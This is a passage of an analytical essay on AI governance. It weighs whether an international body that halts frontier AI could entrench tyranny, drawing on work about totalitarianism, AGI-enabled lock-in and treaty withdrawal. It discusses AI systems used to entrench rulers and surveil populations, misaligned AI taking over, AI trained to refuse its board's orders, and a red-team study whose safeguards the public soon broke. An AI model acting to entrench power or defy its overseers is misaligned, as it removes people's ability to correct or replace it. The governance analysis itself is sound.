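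The difficulty is that someone must decide when the lower authority has failed. The European Union has a procedure for this. If national parliaments use a third of their votes to object that a proposed law should be left to member states, the European Commission must reconsider it. Parliaments reached this threshold only three times between 2009 and 2016. The Commission withdrew one proposal, while denying that the objection was correct, and went ahead with the other two. The Union's court struck down no laws for violating subsidiarity in the principle's first thirty years.

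A world body on AI would probably be even less inclined to leave things alone, because its officials could argue that one careless country might kill everyone. National parliaments would be better protected if they could block an extension of its powers rather than only ask it to reconsider. But that would add another veto, which a country hiding a dangerous project could also use.

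## Whether its power could become permanent

Parliaments, courts and foreign governments can restrain a world body as long as it needs their help. If it stopped needing them and became tyrannical, people could still hope to outlast it, since the worst regimes of the twentieth century mostly fell or softened within a lifetime. How reassuring this is depends on what brought those regimes down and whether it would also work against a world state.

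### How tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calls governments totalitarian if they try to remake human nature, which leads them to control nearly everything and to kill on a huge scale. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, and Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao ruled for life, but their systems softened under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm largely for themselves.

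Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good, so the failures of these systems don't explain why they changed. Caplan thinks the new leaders were simply unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They had lost faith in the system partly because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were especially likely to see this. A regime could keep its officials from seeing it by cutting the country off, as Albania and North Korea did. But it would then learn little from abroad, and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk.

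Crowds brought down some regimes too, usually after soldiers or officials stopped defending them. The Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. In Beijing in June 1989, the army obeyed its orders and crushed the protests.

The table shows which of these causes would still work against a halting body and against a sole-developer body that had gained a decisive strategic advantage and ruled through loyal AI.

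| What ended tyrannies | Example | Halting body | Sole developer ruling through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Remains, since states keep their armies | Gone |
| Foreign example | Soviet Union, 1980s | Remains | Gone |
| Succession | China after Mao | Remains | Gone if AI preserves the rulers' values |
| Revolt | Romania, 1989 | Remains | Very unlikely to succeed |
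| Defection by officials | Romanian army, 1989 | Remains | Gone if machines do the work |

A world state without advanced AI would fall in between. It would have no foreign enemies or rivals, but its leaders would still die and its soldiers could still refuse to shoot.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork.

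They also imply that he thought a single world government fairly unlikely. If its probability is *x* and every other outcome carries at least the 0.1 per cent risk, then 25*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) can't be more than 5, so *x* is at most about 20 per cent.

Caplan assumes that any world government would begin as a democracy and might then decay. In a footnote, he reports Bostrom's objection that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Bostrom also objects that a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the others without any democratic stage. Caplan replies that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough to do this. That seems too confident about AI, because even a short lead could grow quickly if AI sped up its own development.

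Caplan's emphasis on succession is also open to question. He worried less about surveillance than about brain scans and genetic tests that could keep secret sceptics out of a ruling party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators are not totalitarians, so this doesn't refute Caplan, but it suggests that a long-lived leader would still need protection from his colleagues.

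80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, points out in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that to become permanent, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close, but the charity thinks new technology could soon make this possible.

A body that could halt frontier AI would leave about 200 countries in place, so on Caplan's figures the danger is mainly what it might become. His example is a global environmental agency that ends up running much of its members' domestic policy and might eventually become a political union. This is much like the spillover that Haas described.

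### How AI could preserve a regime's values

Lock-in means that an institution or a set of values becomes so entrenched that it will not change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

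Such an institution would first have to preserve its founders' values. Written texts do this imperfectly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AGI could learn the founders' views in great detail and apply them to questions the founders never considered. Computers can correct random errors in stored data, and copies kept in many places would survive any local disaster.

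The institution would also need staff whose values never changed. AGI systems could replace officials and soldiers, whose disloyalty brought down earlier regimes, but the systems' values might drift as they learned from experience. To prevent this, the institution could put each important decision to a fresh copy of the original AI, given only the relevant facts. It could also reset its other systems often, have them supervise each other, and settle doubtful cases by majority vote.

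Voting among several AIs would remove most random mistakes. If each AI were wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five about 0.001 per cent. But copies of one AI would probably share its systematic errors, and adding more votes would not correct those.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven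 times the world's output. If prices fell sixfold each decade, the slowest historical rate they cite, the cost would be about $3 trillion a year after thirty years.

They argue that lock-in is feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They are fairly sure that values could be stored and rivals suppressed, but less sure that AI could be kept loyal, which nobody can yet do reliably. If keeping AI loyal proves too hard, they expect misaligned AI to take over, so that failure would not be reassuring.

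To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would have to keep its yearly risk of collapse to about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody could test whether a design was that reliable, and a single cyberattack might disable every copy of the institution's software. But for an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,400, and a thousand years of tyranny would still be terrible.

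Lock-in does not have to be tyrannical. The same methods could protect the right to vote or a ban on certain weapons, and an institution could resist every change except those made democratically. It could also become permanent without its founders planning for that, if they made it secure for a few decades and then kept extending the period. A body founded to prevent an AI catastrophe could easily do this with good intentions.

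A halting body that obeyed its own ban would not have the AGI that this mechanism relies on. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that somewhat weaker AI might be enough, so the ban would not fully protect against the body's power becoming permanent. Still, their argument applies much more strongly to a sole-developer body.

### One mistake for everyone

A world government could also ruin everybody by mistake. Robin Hanson has compared it to a person whose mood changes every month. To live for 83 years, that person must get through about a thousand months without once becoming suicidal. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he has long worried that a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid people to colonise the universe.

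When there are many governments, others can often make up for one government's mistake. After Portugal turned Columbus down, Spain funded his voyage. But this works only if a mistake mostly harms the country that makes it. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance per century of making a ruinous mistake. With one world government, the chance of ruin for everyone is 1 per cent. With ten independent governments that can each ruin only themselves, the chance that all ten do so is practically zero. If any of the ten can ruin the whole world, the chance of ruin for everyone rises to almost 10 per cent.

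Hanson's argument therefore applies well to economic policy or bans on useful research, but poorly to dangerous AI, where one country's mistake might kill everyone. The comparison with suicide also exaggerates how quickly a government can act on a mood, because many officials would have to take part in a plan to end civilisation, and they would usually have time to change their minds.

Slow decay is more plausible. *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that some kinds of systems decay and die with age, and that global governance might make the world as a whole decay faster. A decaying AI agency might overlook a dangerous project or keep a ban long after it had become pointless, but it would not bring down everything else. Hanson now thinks he missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. This closely resembles the lock-in that Finnveden and his co-authors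 describe.

### Fear as a pretext

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the software company Palantir, thinks a world tyranny will come to power through fear of catastrophe. In an interview with *The New York Times* in June 2025, he put this in religious terms, saying that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. He developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. According to press reports based on recordings, he described the Antichrist of this century as someone who wants to stop all science, and named Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

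Rulers have used fear in this way. Hitler's government suspended civil liberties the day after the Reichstag fire in 1933. But the fire was real, and rulers can exploit real dangers. Thiel's warning is a reason to watch how people use the fear of AI, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken. The fear of nuclear war, which was at least as widespread, did not produce a world state.

The suspicion also applies to people who dismiss the danger. An investor in AI might have his own reasons to portray its critics as servants of tyranny. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Thiel for *The New York Times*, suggested that such a ruler might use the tools of surveillance and war that Thiel's companies were building.

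Caplan had already given a more careful version of the warning. He thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger to the world. In one of his scarier scenarios, exaggerated fears of doom are used to justify a world government. But he accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. Whether the risk is worth taking therefore depends on the size of the danger, and people who stand to gain power from an emergency should not be the only judges of whether there is one.

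### How limits on AI could end

If fear can outlast a danger, the founders of a body that can halt frontier AI should decide early how its limits will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines nine treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit terms mainly cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

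Finke assumes a limit on training compute that members could raise in steps as the danger fell. He judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, which he ranks by importance. The first is accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it. The second is preservation of sovereignty, or whether a government has a way out if it changes its mind about the risks. The third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that somebody has met the condition. The fourth is precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked before.

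| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one member withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

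Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but nobody knows how much would be enough. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have relaxed their limits too soon.

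Finke therefore recommends starting with a fixed five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This protects well against a permanent ban, because the limits would lapse unless governments agreed to keep them. It is riskier as protection against AI. Finke notes that companies expecting the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing to build. A government that wanted the limits to expire might also reject every condition the organisation proposed.

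### Easy withdrawal and a reliable halt

Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to train a frontier model. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, so a member that gave four months' notice could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

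Four months is a short notice period, since nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites have longer ones. MIRI's draft agreement would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

The condition about chips matters more than the length of notice. A departing country that had kept 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about seven hours. The other members would get almost no warning beyond the notice period. If the country had to rebuild its data centres first, they would have months more to negotiate or threaten.

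One member's departure can also end an agreement. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited the size of battle fleets since 1922, and the treaty lapsed for every member two years later. Such a departure becomes more likely as the number of important members grows. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the rest, the chance that none had left after twenty years would be about 45 per cent with two members and less than 2 per cent with ten.

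Founders could leave out the withdrawal clause, as the drafters of the UN Charter did. Under general treaty law, a member can then usually leave lawfully only if the others consent or the founders meant to allow it. But Finke warns that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to break the agreement. It might do so secretly, which would be worse for the others than an announced withdrawal.

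As a partial solution, the inspectors' special powers and the agency's budget could lapse every few years unless members renewed them, while governments remained bound not to build dangerous AI. A failed renewal would then weaken enforcement without immediately allowing a race to build it. But governments might not trust a ban for long without inspectors.

### A temporary charter and who could enforce its expiry

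Forethought wants the first AGI project to have a charter that expires after a set number of years, with a binding agreement to negotiate a new one. It argues that nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with AGI, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help. Founders may also accept unequal votes more easily if they expect to renegotiate them.

Forethought cites Intelsat, the satellite organisation, as a precedent. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973 with permanent ones that reduced American control. The United States needed other countries as customers and partners, and some of them could eventually have launched their own satellites. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would not need anyone in this way.

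Ancient Rome shows what can happen when the holder of temporary power controls the army. Roman dictators traditionally served no more than six months. Sulla and Julius Caesar, whose soldiers were loyal to them personally, took the office without that limit. Sulla resigned, but Caesar had himself made dictator for life.

Before the project gained its advantage, member states could enforce the expiry date by withholding money, chips or access to data centres. Afterwards, they would need a physical shutdown mechanism that the project could not remove. They would have to keep that mechanism working for years and be willing to use it, even though their own economies might depend on the project.

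The AI itself could also enforce the charter's expiry date. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a stable institution would pursue its values until something outside stopped it, or until those values implied that it should stop. Founders could in principle train the project's AI to refuse the board's orders once the charter expired, using the same methods that might make a tyranny permanent.

If the board can retrain the AI, it can remove the deadline. But if nobody can retrain it, the founders have locked in a rule that might be badly worded, and people would have to live with the AI's interpretation of "expired". The founders would also need to be very sure that the AI would obey. It would be safer for the charter to expire before the project builds an AI able to dominate the world, so that members renegotiate while they still have some power over the project.

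### Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

The risk of permanent tyranny has to be compared with the risk that the body would reduce. Suppose, using invented figures, that an international body would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent. If permanent tyranny and the catastrophe are equally bad, the body is worth having only if it adds less than 6 percentage points to the chance of tyranny.

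If tyranny is *w* times as bad as catastrophe, the body can acceptably raise the risk of tyranny by up to 6/*w* points. That limit is 12 points for someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, and 3 for someone who thinks it is twice as bad. Caplan observes that three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years of the Khmer Rouge, but suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. A tyranny that people might overthrow would be less bad than a permanent one.

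How much risk of tyranny is acceptable also depends on the alternative to the body. Competing developers might cause a catastrophe but leave power divided. A state or company with its own monopoly might be nearly as good as an international body at preventing a catastrophe, but more likely to become a tyrant. The last three columns show the highest chance of tyranny at which the body, with its 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, would still be the better choice.

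| Alternative | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Limit if tyranny is half as bad | Limit if equally bad | Limit if twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | 10% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| One company's monopoly | 7% | 6% | 12% | 9% | 7.5% |
| One state's monopoly | 5% | 10% | 12% | 11% | 10.5% |

Whether an international body is preferable to competing developers depends heavily on how bad one thinks tyranny is. That judgement hardly matters when the alternative is a single state's monopoly, because either arrangement would prevent most catastrophes and the choice depends mainly on which is less likely to become a tyranny. People who expect one country to win the AI race should therefore be more willing to accept an international body than people who expect competition to continue, even if both groups fear tyranny equally.

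Caplan's estimates do not settle the matter. Moving from his 0.1 per cent to his 25 per cent would add almost 25 points to the chance of tyranny, far more than the 6 points in the example. But the higher estimate assumes that only one country is left, and both cover the next thousand years. A halting body that relied on 200 governments for its force would presumably add much less, while a sole developer with a decisive lead might add more, and sooner.

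The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose an easy withdrawal clause would lower the chance of tyranny by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of catastrophe by 3, because members might leave and start building frontier AI. The clause would be worth including only if tyranny were more than one and a half times as bad as catastrophe. Governments that agreed on every probability could still disagree about including it, because they might judge the two outcomes differently.
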